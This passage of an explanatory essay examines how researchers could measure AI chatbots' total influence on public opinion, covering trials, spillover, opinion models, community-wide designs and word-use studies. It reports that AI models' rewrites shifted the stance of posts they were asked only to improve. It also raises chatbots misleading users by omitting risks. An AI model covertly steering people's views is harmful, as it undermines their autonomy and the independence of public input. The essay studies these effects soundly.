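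The ratio of the two is 0.3, the same as the stubbornness, and this is no accident. Call the average starting opinion A and the long-run average L. The shielded people average λA + (1 − λ)L, because they combine their own starting opinions with the true opinions of their contacts. The rest of the population averages L. The difference is

L − λA − (1 − λ)L = λ(L − A)

Under the formula's conditions, the average would have stayed at A without AI, so the total effect is L − A. The trial recovers exactly the fraction λ of this effect. The rest cancels because many rounds of edits have already influenced the opinions of the shielded people's contacts, and shielding does not change those opinions. The derivation also requires that researchers shield too few people to change the average.

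The fraction does not depend on m or ν. They determine how large the total effect is, but the trial recovers the same share of it. Keeping the AI's behavior fixed and changing only the stubbornness gives:

| Stubbornness | Total effect | Effect in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.193 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| 0.6 | 0.035 | 0.021 |

The AI's total effect is more than five times as large in the most open population as in the most stubborn one, but the trial's estimate is slightly smaller in the open population. Open-minded people are easier for the AI to influence, and they also take on more of its influence secondhand, which the trial can't detect.

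A randomized trial can reveal more about the total effect in this model than in the equation. In the equation, b and g are unrelated, so knowing b reveals nothing about gS. In the model, the same edits produce both effects, so researchers who knew the population's stubbornness could divide 0.029 by 0.3 to recover the total. A true effect of exactly zero in the trial would also imply a total effect of zero. In practice, researchers would have to estimate stubbornness and assume that AI influences people only through edited posts. A trial too small to distinguish 0.03 from zero would miss all three of the total effects in the table.

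#### Simulations on a real network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the model on part of Twitter's network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They dropped the simplifying assumptions and used edits estimated from Gemma's actual rewrites. In one set of simulations, 60% of users had Gemma edit all their posts about abortion, and the long-run average shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Shifts were larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the minority.

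The multiple of 8.9 measures amplification, not how many points opinion moved. If edits push some posts up and others down, the average one-off bias can be tiny, and even a modest shift will be a large multiple of it. The users were also simulated and followed the update rule by design. Experiments with real people have supported the underlying Friedkin–Johnsen model, but nobody has measured this kind of amplification on a real platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a study that does.

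### Causes that everyone shares

Epidemiologists have an older version of the argument. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguished the question of why one person gets a disease when another doesn't from the question of why a population has as many cases as it does. Studies that compare people within a population can answer only the first question. If everyone is equally exposed to a necessary cause, these studies will miss it and identify only what makes some people more susceptible. In a country where everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers relying on them would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

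Research on AI and opinion could go wrong in the same way. If AI had changed almost everyone's views, researchers might find that the views of younger or less opinionated people had changed the most, and attribute the change to age or personality.

Rose was writing about observational studies, however, and experiments can sometimes do better. In the country of smokers, researchers could persuade half of a group of volunteers to quit and find, decades later, that the quitters had less lung cancer than the rest. This would work because a person's main exposure comes from their own cigarettes. Researchers can likewise withhold a chatbot, but they can't withhold the opinions of friends who have used one. Rose's argument therefore applies to a randomized trial only for the part of AI's influence that people can't escape by giving up AI themselves.

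Shared influence may also build up with little effect and then reach a tipping point, which neither the equation nor the simple version of the opinion model allows for. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a power grid. In its example, researchers suspect that surges in demand cause blackouts, so they create surges at randomly chosen substations. If they choose only a few, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails, but if they choose enough, the whole grid goes down, including the control substations. In both cases the substations with surges look the same as the controls, so the researchers wrongly conclude that surges don't cause blackouts.

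Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that social media creates the same difficulty. Researchers can switch a person to a chronological news feed, but that person still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm. To measure the effect on a whole society, researchers would have to randomize societies or, ideally, worlds.

The analogy is imperfect because a blackout is obvious. The researchers would notice that both groups had lost power just after the surges began, and would suspect the surges whatever the comparison showed. A gradual change in opinion about AI would not be so obvious, and it could have many other causes. The grid example illustrates what a tipping point would do to an experiment, but it is not evidence that opinions about AI have one.

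### Evidence that AI influence spreads through conversation

The surroundings matter only if people who use AI pass some of its influence on to others. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomized experiments that tested part of this process.

In the first, 97 people, most of them students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to suggest warm replies to some participants and formal replies to others. Each participant then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. On average, a participant's utterance shared 3.00 words with the text ChatGPT had shown them and 2.79 words with the text it had shown someone in the other group. The difference, about one extra word in every five utterances, is small, but chance alone would produce one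 that large only about 2% of the time.

Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so comparing the two versions measures the influence of one style of AI relative to the other, and any influence they shared cancels out. The baseline of 2.79 words includes any words that both versions encouraged, as well as vocabulary that the complaints made unavoidable.

In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over video while a voice assistant played recorded messages. After the assistant named one of the puzzle's main elements, teams used the assistant's term for it about 6 percentage points more often. They also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. This happened even though most participants didn't trust the assistant and 77% didn't regard it as a member of the team.

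Judging by the pronouns they used, teams became more cohesive when the assistant was unhelpful and sounded robotic, perhaps because they united against it, but less cohesive when it was unhelpful and sounded human. Each of these conditions had only five teams, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

These experiments support one step in the critics' argument, that people carry traces of AI into their conversations with others. Neither experiment tested the next step, that these conversations change people who had no contact with the AI. Riedl and colleagues didn't measure whether the interviewers started to talk differently, and everyone on the puzzle teams heard the assistant directly. The experiments measured words, attention and cohesion rather than views on policy. Riedl and colleagues also caution that their results don't show how common such influence is in everyday life, since participants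 had to use the AI as part of the task.

### The cancelled term may be zero

A defender of randomized access can accept all of the algebra and still reply, correctly, that gS may be zero. The subtraction removes gS whether it is 10 points, 0 or −10, and the researchers would report 2 points in each case. Cancellation is therefore not evidence of a large hidden influence, just as a small trial result is not evidence that AI has had little influence overall.

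The dispute over social media shows how this can lead to a stalemate. In experiments run with Meta, researchers changed how the news feed worked, which changed what people saw but had almost no effect on their political attitudes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such null results may reflect the limits of the method. But the results would also be expected if news feeds have little effect on attitudes, and the argument weakens the evidence for a small effect without adding any for a large one.

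The sign of g is uncertain too. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Gemma's edits moved posts in favor of abortion. They also tested X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the AI model Grok adds context to other people's posts, and found the opposite bias. Grok supported the stance of anti-abortion posts more often than that of posts in favor of abortion rights. They traced this to a single instruction from X to challenge "mainstream narratives." The two systems would push a person who used both in opposite directions. In the simple opinion model, two equally strong AIs with neutral points of 0.7 and 0.1 would leave an average opinion of 0.4 unchanged if each edited half of the posts.

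It is unclear how often such offsetting happens. The language models mostly had similar biases when rewriting posts, so their influences would tend to add up. Grok's bias came from a choice by the platform, and other platforms could choose differently.

On questions about AI itself, the surroundings might even push people away from the views that chatbots encourage. People tired of reading AI-written text may come to want stricter rules for it. A trial could then find that access to a chatbot makes people favor looser rules, even though AI's total effect is to make them favor stricter ones, much as the navigation app could save its users time on streets it had congested.

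There is probably no single value of g, either. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with and without an AI model that participants could consult. A neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar participants than in mixed groups. An AI that took sides had more influence when it knew the user's background. Language models played all the participants, so the study can suggest hypotheses about human behavior but does not measure it. If the pattern holds among humans, an estimate of g from one community would not automatically apply to another.

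Defenders still have reason to expect gS to be small because political persuasion has a poor record outside the laboratory. But much of that record comes from experiments that compared people who received an advertisement or a campaigner's visit with people who didn't. Those comparisons also cancel out the effect of anything that reached both groups, such as news coverage of the campaign or arguments with neighbors who had seen the advertisement. They show that one more message rarely changes many minds, but not how much a steady supply of messages has changed everyone's. To estimate gS, researchers need cases in which the shared influences differ.

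## The case for designs that vary the whole environment

Some methodologists accept that comparing individuals cancels out any influence that reaches both arms, but think researchers can still measure it by comparing whole environments. These could be towns with more and less AI, weeks with and without a particular news story, or countries that got an AI tool at different times. Such comparisons include influence that passes from person to person, because people in each environment are affected by those around them as well as by the tool itself. Each design has its own weakness, and nearly all of them need places or periods that differ in how much AI they contain.

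### Towns with different amounts of AI

The most direct approach is to change the amount of AI in whole communities. The statisticians Hudgens and Halloran set out the theory in 2008, and *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) shows how to plan such an experiment. Researchers first randomly assign each community a saturation, which is the share of its members who will get the treatment, and then randomly choose which members get it. Some communities have a saturation of zero, and their members serve as "pure controls".

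In the other communities, some people are not treated but have neighbors who are. Comparing them with the pure controls measures the spillover, because neither group was treated. Comparing everyone in a treated community with the pure controls measures the combined effect of the treatment and its spillover at that community's saturation.

Suppose that half the adults in every town already use a chatbot. As in the earlier equation, a person's own access adds 2 points to their answer, and having all of their contacts use AI, rather than none, adds 20. Researchers recruit the adults who don't use chatbots. They give access to none of them in some towns and to four out of five in others, which raises the share of users in those other towns from 50% to 90%. People who still have no access there average 8 points higher than people without access in the first set of towns, because 0.4 × 20 is 8.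 An ordinary trial within one town would have found only the 2-point effect of a person's own access.

The researchers could then calculate that the 50% of residents who already used AI had moved everyone by 10 points, but only by assuming that these users had the same influence per person as the next 40%. The experiment can't test this assumption because in every town at least half the residents used AI. If the earliest users changed their neighbors' minds and later ones added little, the experiment would find a small spillover even though AI had changed opinion a great deal.

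The design also requires influence to stay within communities. This is reasonable for a farming technique in remote villages but less so for AI, because people in every town read the same national newspapers and use the same platforms. Influence through those channels is the same at every saturation, so it cancels out as before.

A practical obstacle is treating enough of the whole population. Baird and colleagues mention an experiment that sampled every fourth household in a neighborhood and offered the treatment to 80% of those, so the true saturation was 20%. Giving a chatbot to 500 survey volunteers in a town of 100,000 adults would raise the share of adults treated by half a percentage point.

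The experiment would also need many towns. Suppose researchers question 100 people in each of 40 towns, and 5% of the variation in answers lies between towns. By the standard formula for clustered samples, comparing towns using these 4,000 answers is about as precise as using answers from 670 unrelated people. Varying saturation lets researchers detect spillovers, but Baird and colleagues prove that it also makes the simple comparison of treated people with pure controls less precise.

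### Randomizing the week

A national newspaper reaches every town, but its content changes from week to week. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, used this to run experiments on the United States as a whole. They persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to take part. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write articles on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or water. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and flipped a coin to decide which one the outlets would publish in. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

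King and colleagues ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. On the first day, the articles increased posts in the policy area by about 19%. The increase over the week totaled 13,166 posts, about 63% of a normal day's volume. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the position the articles took. The 13,166 posts include some by people who never saw the articles but responded to someone who had. A trial that compared readers with non-readers would have missed these responses.

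Because the design includes everyone, each coin flip yields only one comparison, however many millions of people the articles reach. The design also assumes that effects fade quickly. Page views of the articles fell by 96% between the first day and the sixth, so the assumption looks sound in this case. If the effect never faded, it would carry over into the control week whenever the articles ran first. Those pairs would show no difference, and the average estimate would be half the true effect. Influence that builds up over years would be even harder to detect, because the experiment measures only what one more batch of articles adds to the effect of all the earlier ones.

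An AI developer could use the same method. Each week, it could flip a coin to decide which of two ways its chatbot answers questions about AI policy for everyone in a country, and survey that country throughout. This would capture influence that spreads through conversation within the week. But any influence the two versions share would still cancel out in the comparison.

Counting posts is also different from measuring opinions. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with about 15,000 participants in total, run with Focus Online, a large German news site. The researchers randomly assigned people to true or false articles about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. The articles had large effects on factual beliefs but approximately none on political attitudes or policy preferences.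 Because the researchers randomized individual readers, they did not measure secondhand influence. Still, the results suggest that the national conversation may change without changing what people want.

### Launches, bans and outages

Companies and governments sometimes vary people's access to AI for their own reasons. Researchers can study the effects by comparing trends in the affected places with trends elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose support for a policy rises from 50 to 56 in a country that gets a new AI service and from 48 to 51 in a country that doesn't have it yet. Researchers would attribute 3 of the 6 points to the launch, assuming support would have risen by the other 3 anyway.

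*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions. In October 2023, the site fully launched an AI tool for drafting petitions to users in the United States, Britain and Canada, 11 weeks before users in Australia. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. They estimate that access to the tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, from 110, and made the average pair of petitions 23% more similar. "Implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, where the most frequent verbs had been plain ones such as "stop" and "let".

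Independent raters found the petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive, but the petitions did no better in practice. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise.

Petitioning is close to a public-input process, since petitions tell decision-makers what people want. The researchers estimate that the tool produced over half of the petitions written with access to it. Partly for that reason, a developer that read the petitions would have found the public suddenly more formal and more uniform. The study doesn't show that the writers' own views had become more alike.

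Anything unusual in the one main comparison country could distort the result, and Australia held a national referendum on October 14, 2023, early in the 11 weeks. To guard against such distortions, Corpus and colleagues repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India as additional comparison countries and got similar results. They also assume that people used ChatGPT and other outside tools equally in all the countries. That assumption protects their estimate of the tool's effect, but it also means that any influence those outside tools had in every country cancels out of the comparison.

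A ban varies access to a general chatbot rather than to one website's tool. In spring 2023, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after an order from the national data protection authority. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares open-source software developers in Italy with similar developers elsewhere. The Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

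Productivity responds quickly because a programmer either has the tool that day or doesn't. Opinions may not respond to a ban at all. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such studies to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. If chatbots had gradually made Italians more relaxed about AI, four weeks without ChatGPT would probably have left most of that change in place. A ban therefore measures the effect of taking AI away, which equals the effect of introducing it only if the change is reversible.

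Outages have the same problem, but more severely. They usually last hours and often affect users in many countries at once, so researchers have to compare one hour with another. That comparison could show how much people depend on a chatbot for work due that day, but little about views that formed over several years.

### A comparison group made of words

Where AI arrived everywhere at once, researchers can sometimes compare parts of the outcome that AI would affect with parts it would not. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, asked whether people had begun to talk like ChatGPT. No English-speaking country was untouched by ChatGPT, so the researchers compared words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do with words it uses about as often.

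They first measured its preferences. They took human-written texts, such as scientific abstracts, emails and student essays, and had several versions of the model behind ChatGPT improve them with instructions such as "Please polish this text". For each word they calculated the share of texts that contained it before and after editing, p(human) and p(GPT). A word's GPT score is the difference in log-odds:

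score = ln[p(GPT) / (1 − p(GPT))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))]

A score of zero means editing doesn't change how common the word is. A word that appears in 1% of the original texts and 35% of the edited ones scores about 4. In the final scores, which are based on scientific abstracts, "delve" ranks highest at more than 4, followed by words such as "underscore", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous".

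The researchers then transcribed 360,445 academic talks from YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes, about 740,000 hours of speech in total. For each favored word they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected words, to estimate how often speakers would have used the favored word if ChatGPT had never appeared. To find unaffected words, they took the tenth of the vocabulary with GPT scores closest to zero and selected the 100 words nearest in meaning to the favored one. They weighted these to match the favored word's monthly use in the four years before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, then used the mix to estimate its use without ChatGPT over the next 18 months.

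In the academic talks, use of "delve" rose well above the predicted level (p = 0.010). The researchers calculated the p-value by repeating the whole procedure for each comparison word, as if ChatGPT had favored that word instead, and checking how often the prediction failed as badly as it did for "delve". With about 100 comparison words, they would get 0.010 if the prediction failed worst for "delve". They also tried false ChatGPT release dates over the preceding two years, and the gap was largest with the real date.

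Many of the other words ChatGPT favors most grew by 25% to 50% a year relative to their synthetic controls, which compounds to 40% to 84% over 18 months. Some favored words did not change significantly, but none of the top ones declined significantly, and the words that grew were mostly those with high scores. An unrelated change in academic fashion is therefore a less likely explanation, since it would have to have increased the use of the same words that ChatGPT favors.

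Some speakers may have read out text that ChatGPT wrote. This is less likely in the podcasts, because the researchers kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. "Delve" became significantly more common in podcasts about business (p = 0.04), education (p = 0.04), and science and technology (p = 0.03), but the change was not significant in those about sports (p = 0.66) or religion and spirituality (p = 0.29). Yakura and colleagues suggest that the word spread first in fields with more exposure to ChatGPT's writing. But the podcast evidence is weaker than the evidence from talks, because none of the three increases would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five categories. The nonsignificant result for sports also does not show that sports podcasts were unaffected.

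A change in the use of one word can also affect the use of others. If speakers say "delve" instead of a similar word, the similar word becomes rarer, and a synthetic control that includes it will predict too little use of "delve" and exaggerate the effect. The researchers repeated the analysis for "delve" with randomly chosen comparison words, which should mostly avoid this problem, and still found the effect.

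This study can detect influence that individual trials miss because it measures the speech of a whole community. If a lecturer picked up "delve" from a colleague and never used ChatGPT, the lecture still counts toward the total. The study cannot separate this secondhand influence from direct use, but neither cancels out of the result.

#### A second podcast study

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) looked for the same shift in 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They compared episodes from roughly 2019 to 2021 with episodes from 2023 to 2025. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the podcasts, and together they became about 23% more common. The 87 synonyms used as a baseline became about 3% more common, which was not statistically significant.

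The individual words are less consistent. Fourteen of the 20 rose and six fell, including significant declines for "crucial" and "realm". "Delve" rose by 47%, but it appeared only about 30 times in the earlier period and 50 times in the later one, too few to rule out chance.

Changes in what the podcasts discussed could explain part of the result. "Align" rose significantly, for example, and guests on technology shows had more reason to talk about aligning AI after 2022. Lex Fridman's show also supplied about a fifth of the earlier words and nearly a third of the later ones. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift or the language was already changing. The study is useful support for Yakura and colleagues because it used different recordings and a different word list, but it does not establish the cause by itself.

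### New versions of ChatGPT as events

Chatbots might narrow people's ideas as well as spread particular words. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users with added authority and then learn from those users again. People may treat the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they and others told it. A population could then become increasingly confident in a false belief.

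One mathematical model has a single AI and N − 1 users. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group will not settle on the truth, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are even slightly above 0.1.

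Whether that condition is met depends largely on how λ₁ changes as the number of users grows. If the AI averages its users, each user gets a weight of 1/(N − 1) and the condition reduces to λ₂ > 1, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall in larger groups, and that fact-checking and other outside information work against lock-in.

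They tested part of the idea on WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Everyone on the site moved to a new version of a model on the same day, so there was no comparison group. They therefore used a regression kink design, which looks for a bend in the trend at the moment of the change. Most other influences on what people write about, such as the seasons or the growth of the site, should change smoothly and leave no bend.

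Their main outcome was the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. They arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ideas on the same branch, and measured how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. At all three version changes with enough data, the trend in diversity bent downward.

The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. For one of the three changes, the result depended on how the researchers measured diversity. They also followed the most active 1% of users, to guard against changes in who used the site. Among these users, all six measures pointed toward lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

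Even a clear bend would not show why diversity fell. A new version of the chatbot may have learned from recent human data, but it may also write longer answers or handle some tasks better, and either could change what people ask. Messages to it are also an uncertain guide to beliefs, because someone who asks for help with a school essay on abortion is not stating a view. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and call for randomized experiments. They suggest researchers without access to a developer's systems could use a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows its users.

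### From vocabulary to values

The studies of word use are the best evidence so far that something from AI can spread quickly through a whole community. For public input, though, the question is whether values spread the same way.

Yakura and colleagues could answer their question because they could use words that ChatGPT had not affected as a comparison, but it is hard to identify opinions that AI has not affected. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had language models edit posts on contested topics, the edits shifted the posts' stance, so views on abortion are a doubtful comparison for views on AI. Opinions also depend on one another. Someone who comes to distrust technology companies may change their mind about privacy, taxes and AI agents together. A synthetic control for views on AI agents, built from views on privacy and taxes, would then hide part of the change.

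The influence of chatbots' writing is harder to isolate for opinions about AI than for use of the word "delve", because ChatGPT's release gave everyone new reasons to think about AI but no independent reason to say "delve". Even a perfect synthetic control for support for AI regulation would estimate the effect of everything that followed the release, including news of lost jobs and people's own experience of useful tools. Most people would regard at least some of that as ordinary learning, and the design could not separate it from the influence of what chatbots wrote.

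Researchers could partly get around this by scoring opinions as Yakura and colleagues scored words. They would put hundreds of old survey questions to chatbots, measure how far the answers differed from the public's before 2022, and test whether opinion has since moved furthest on the questions with the largest differences. A match would suggest that chatbots influenced opinion. But chatbots might give answers typical of, say, younger or more educated people, and the public might have been moving toward those answers anyway. Checking for that would require several surveys from before the release, and many questions are repeated too rarely or with different wording.

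Words are also easier to change than opinions. Accepting that an AI agent may spend one's money could have consequences that saying "delve" does not. In the studies above, the AI tool changed petitions a great deal without bringing them more support, and false news changed readers' beliefs but not their policy preferences. The spread of vocabulary shows that AI influence can reach many people, but not that it changes what they want.

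### When the differences disappear

Environment-wide comparisons work best while adoption is uneven. Suppose the share of AI users ranges from 20% in some towns to 60% in others. If being surrounded entirely by users rather than by none raises a person's answers by 20 points, this influence alone should make answers differ by 8 points between the towns with the lowest and highest adoption. Once every town is between 85% and 95%, the same influence produces a difference of only 2 points. Researchers would need about 16 times as many towns to estimate it with the same relative precision, because precision improves with the square root of the number of towns.

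Meanwhile, the total influence of AI would have grown from between 4 and 12 points in the first case to between 17 and 19 in the second, and it would be largest when it was hardest to measure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the same point about social media. Researchers used the gradual spread of the internet to compare places with and without it, until few places lacked it. The last places to adopt a technology also tend to be unusual in other ways, such as income or age, which makes them poor comparisons for the rest.

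National borders only partly separate people from AI influence. A government can block a chatbot, but its citizens may still read foreign newspapers, watch foreign videos and use platforms full of posts that AI helped to write. If a third of what they read comes from countries where AI remains available, a complete ban on domestic use removes only about two thirds of the AI influence in their reading. A comparison with a country that has no ban would then underestimate AI's effect by a third. The error would be larger in a small country that shares a language with a big one. King and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the whole United States as one unit, but doing the same for AI would mean treating the whole world as one unit, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

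### Platforms that people share with AI agents

Some participants in online discussions may be AI agents posing as people. A change to the platform could affect humans and agents differently, and an average over all accounts would mix the two effects.

*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) offers a way to estimate a change's effect on humans without knowing which accounts are human. Software first gives each account a probability of being human. The researchers randomly vary which accounts get the change and how many get it over time. They then form groups of accounts that differ in their expected share of humans and how often their members got the change.

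In a large group, the average outcome depends on what share of the accounts are human, not on which ones are. The researchers fit an equation that relates each group's average to its share of humans, its exposure to the change, and the state of the whole platform in the previous period. They use the equation to predict how the humans would behave if every account got the change and if none did. The difference between the two predictions is a total effect, which includes influence that passes between accounts.

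A test of the new method used a simulated dating forum with 100 "human" and 100 AI accounts. Showing an account a story about a happy couple raised engagement, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, by 0.505 for the human accounts and lowered it by 0.418 for the AI accounts, so the average over all accounts barely moved. Standard methods therefore found almost no effect. With a moderately accurate classifier, the new method's estimates for the human accounts were off by only 0.037 on average.

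The test shows that the calculation can work, but not whether it works for people, because a language model played both the human and the AI accounts. The method also needs reliable probabilities and a platform that lets researchers randomize the change repeatedly. In the final round, its error was larger with the most accurate classifier than with the others. Overman and colleagues attribute this to groups that differed less in their mix of humans and AI, which left less variation for fitting the equation.

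Overman and colleagues estimate what happens to people when a platform with AI agents changes. A developer could use their method to test how a new feature affects the humans in an online forum about AI rules. The method would not measure the influence that AI already has there, because the agents are present in both of the predicted worlds.

### Combining experiments, trends and models

Since each design fails for a different reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose using several together. Experiments would measure how individuals respond. Researchers would then use a mathematical model to predict from those responses the effect on a whole population, and check the prediction against observed trends.

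Community notes, which are corrections that users attach to misleading posts, are one example. Experiments found that notes make people much less likely to share a post. Researchers put that reduction into a model of how posts spread, fitted to data from the 2020 US election. They predicted that notes would hardly reduce the number of people who saw misinformation, because popular posts spread widely before a note appears. Later observational studies confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement much.

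The same approach could work for the opinion model of Tsirtsis and colleagues. One experiment would shield a few people from AI edits, another would measure how stubborn people are, and the model would turn the two results into an estimate of how far AI has moved average opinion. Surveys from before and after the edits began should show a shift of roughly that size, unless something else also changed opinion. If the surveys showed no shift, either the model is wrong or another influence offset the AI's.

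Agreement between methods is convincing only if they don't share a flaw. A saturation experiment, a staggered launch and an individual trial could all agree and still miss an influence that reached every participant through the same national media. This makes records from before November 2022 especially valuable, because they show what people said before ChatGPT existed. Researchers can still find and analyze these records, but they can't add questions that weren't asked at the time.

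## The case against an AI-free baseline

Surveys from before ChatGPT are valuable to researchers who want to learn what people would think if AI had never influenced them. Some philosophers, political theorists and social scientists would question that aim. Many of them were writing about law or social media, but their arguments also apply to AI.

### Opinions have always had a medium

To calculate AI's total effect, researchers have to decide what a world without AI would be like. It might lack only chatbots, or it might also lack the translation software and recommendation systems that people used for years before ChatGPT. People would also do something else with the time they now spend on chatbots. Suppose their average answer to a public-input question would be 40 if they listened to talk radio and 55 if they read library books. If today's average is 60, the total effect is 20 points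 or 5, depending on which world the researchers choose.

Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, similarly argued that people tend to value a right more if the law has already given it to them. Since some law always determines who may pollute, nobody can identify the preferences people would have without law. This is a problem for economists, who often advise governments to find out how much people value clean air and then provide that much. The same may be true of rules for AI. People who have always been able to delete their chatbot history may value that ability more than people who never had it, so a survey about it may partly measure what developers already offer.

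The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* applies this thinking to political opinion in general. It argues that people form their preferences in families and groups, seldom by introspection, and that a public depends on feedback between its members, whether or not technology carries it. One of its examples is the US debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families. Reaching a compromise took a decade, and the debate changed what the participants considered acceptable, so their earlier opinions would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.

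These arguments show that no public is free of all influence, but an AI-free public only has to be free of AI's influence. Unlike a public without law, a public without ChatGPT existed within every adult's lifetime, and surveys recorded what many people thought then. The arguments are stronger for questions about AI itself, because there is little earlier opinion to recover. In 2021, for example, few people had a view on whether an AI agent should need approval before paying a bill.

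Public input can also be independent without being free of all influence. Every juror has been influenced by something, but a court would dismiss one whom the defendant had coached. Schools and newspapers also influence people's views of AI, but AI developers don't run them. A chatbot's influence is a special concern because the public is being asked to judge the company that made it.

### Learning is not contamination

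Suppose a woman opposes letting AI agents make bank transfers. She asks a chatbot how the agents work, learns correctly that her bank can require her approval for each transfer, and drops her objection. Her change of mind is part of AI's total effect, although few people would object to it if she had learned the same thing from a newspaper. If AI has raised support for such agents by 10 points and 7 of those come from accurate learning, subtracting all 10 to estimate an AI-free baseline would remove the effect of that learning along with the distortion.

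Researchers could try to subtract only the bad influence. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and people's autonomy. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The word "deliberately" also excludes unintended influence. Language models shifted the stance of posts they had been told only to improve, and probably nobody intended the shift. A chatbot could also mislead people with true statements if it usually mentioned the benefits of AI agents and left out the risks.

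Sometimes people's preferences change without any argument. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about preferences that adapt to what is available, like those of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People who have only ever used chatbots that store their conversations may similarly stop wanting privacy. Sunstein thought that such adaptation could discredit a preference as a guide to policy.

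Asking people whether they stand by their views may not reveal the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that a manipulated person's reflections may be as tainted as the views themselves. Philosophers such as John Christman therefore hold that autonomy depends partly on how people came to be as they are. This supports the critics of randomized access, because it makes the history of an opinion matter.

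However, according to the encyclopedia, any plausible account of basic autonomy must also count most adults as autonomous. If exposure to AI were enough to make an opinion inauthentic, almost nobody would have authentic opinions once AI was everywhere. A workable test would have to distinguish between kinds of exposure, which the total effect can't do because it combines them all into one number.

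### Whether anyone could use the answer

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the question of whether the world would be better off without social media "unanswerable, and unactionable." They compare it to asking what America would be like if the car had not become its main form of transport. Even a reliable answer could do little more than motivate an attempt to remove social media, and they consider removal thinkable only for particular groups, such as children in Australia.

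Critics of an AI-free baseline recommend testing specific design choices instead. An AI developer could, for example, build one chatbot that volunteers opposing arguments and another that answers only what the user asks, then compare them. The alternative in such a test is well defined, unlike a 2026 without AI, which nobody can create. Researchers can also leave a small design change in place for longer than a ban on AI, and the result can guide policy.

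This is good advice for improving chatbots, but it does not avoid the problem of shared influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that tests of collective outcomes must allow for spillovers between users, so a developer would still need to vary the chatbot across whole towns or weeks.

The argument that total effects are useless also seems too strong when applied to public input. Suppose support for looser safety rules has risen by 12 points and a developer learns that its chatbots caused 10 of them. Without withdrawing any product, the developer could postpone loosening the rules, give more weight to older surveys, or ask the public again after presenting the arguments its chatbots tend to leave out. An estimate near zero would be useful too, because the developer could then rely more on its surveys.

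Some decisions don't require an estimate of AI's influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that ethical and legal reasons may be enough to justify changing how platforms distribute content. A rule against chatbots lobbying users about AI regulation could rest on the developer's conflict of interest, whether or not the lobbying works.

### Deliberation as the standard

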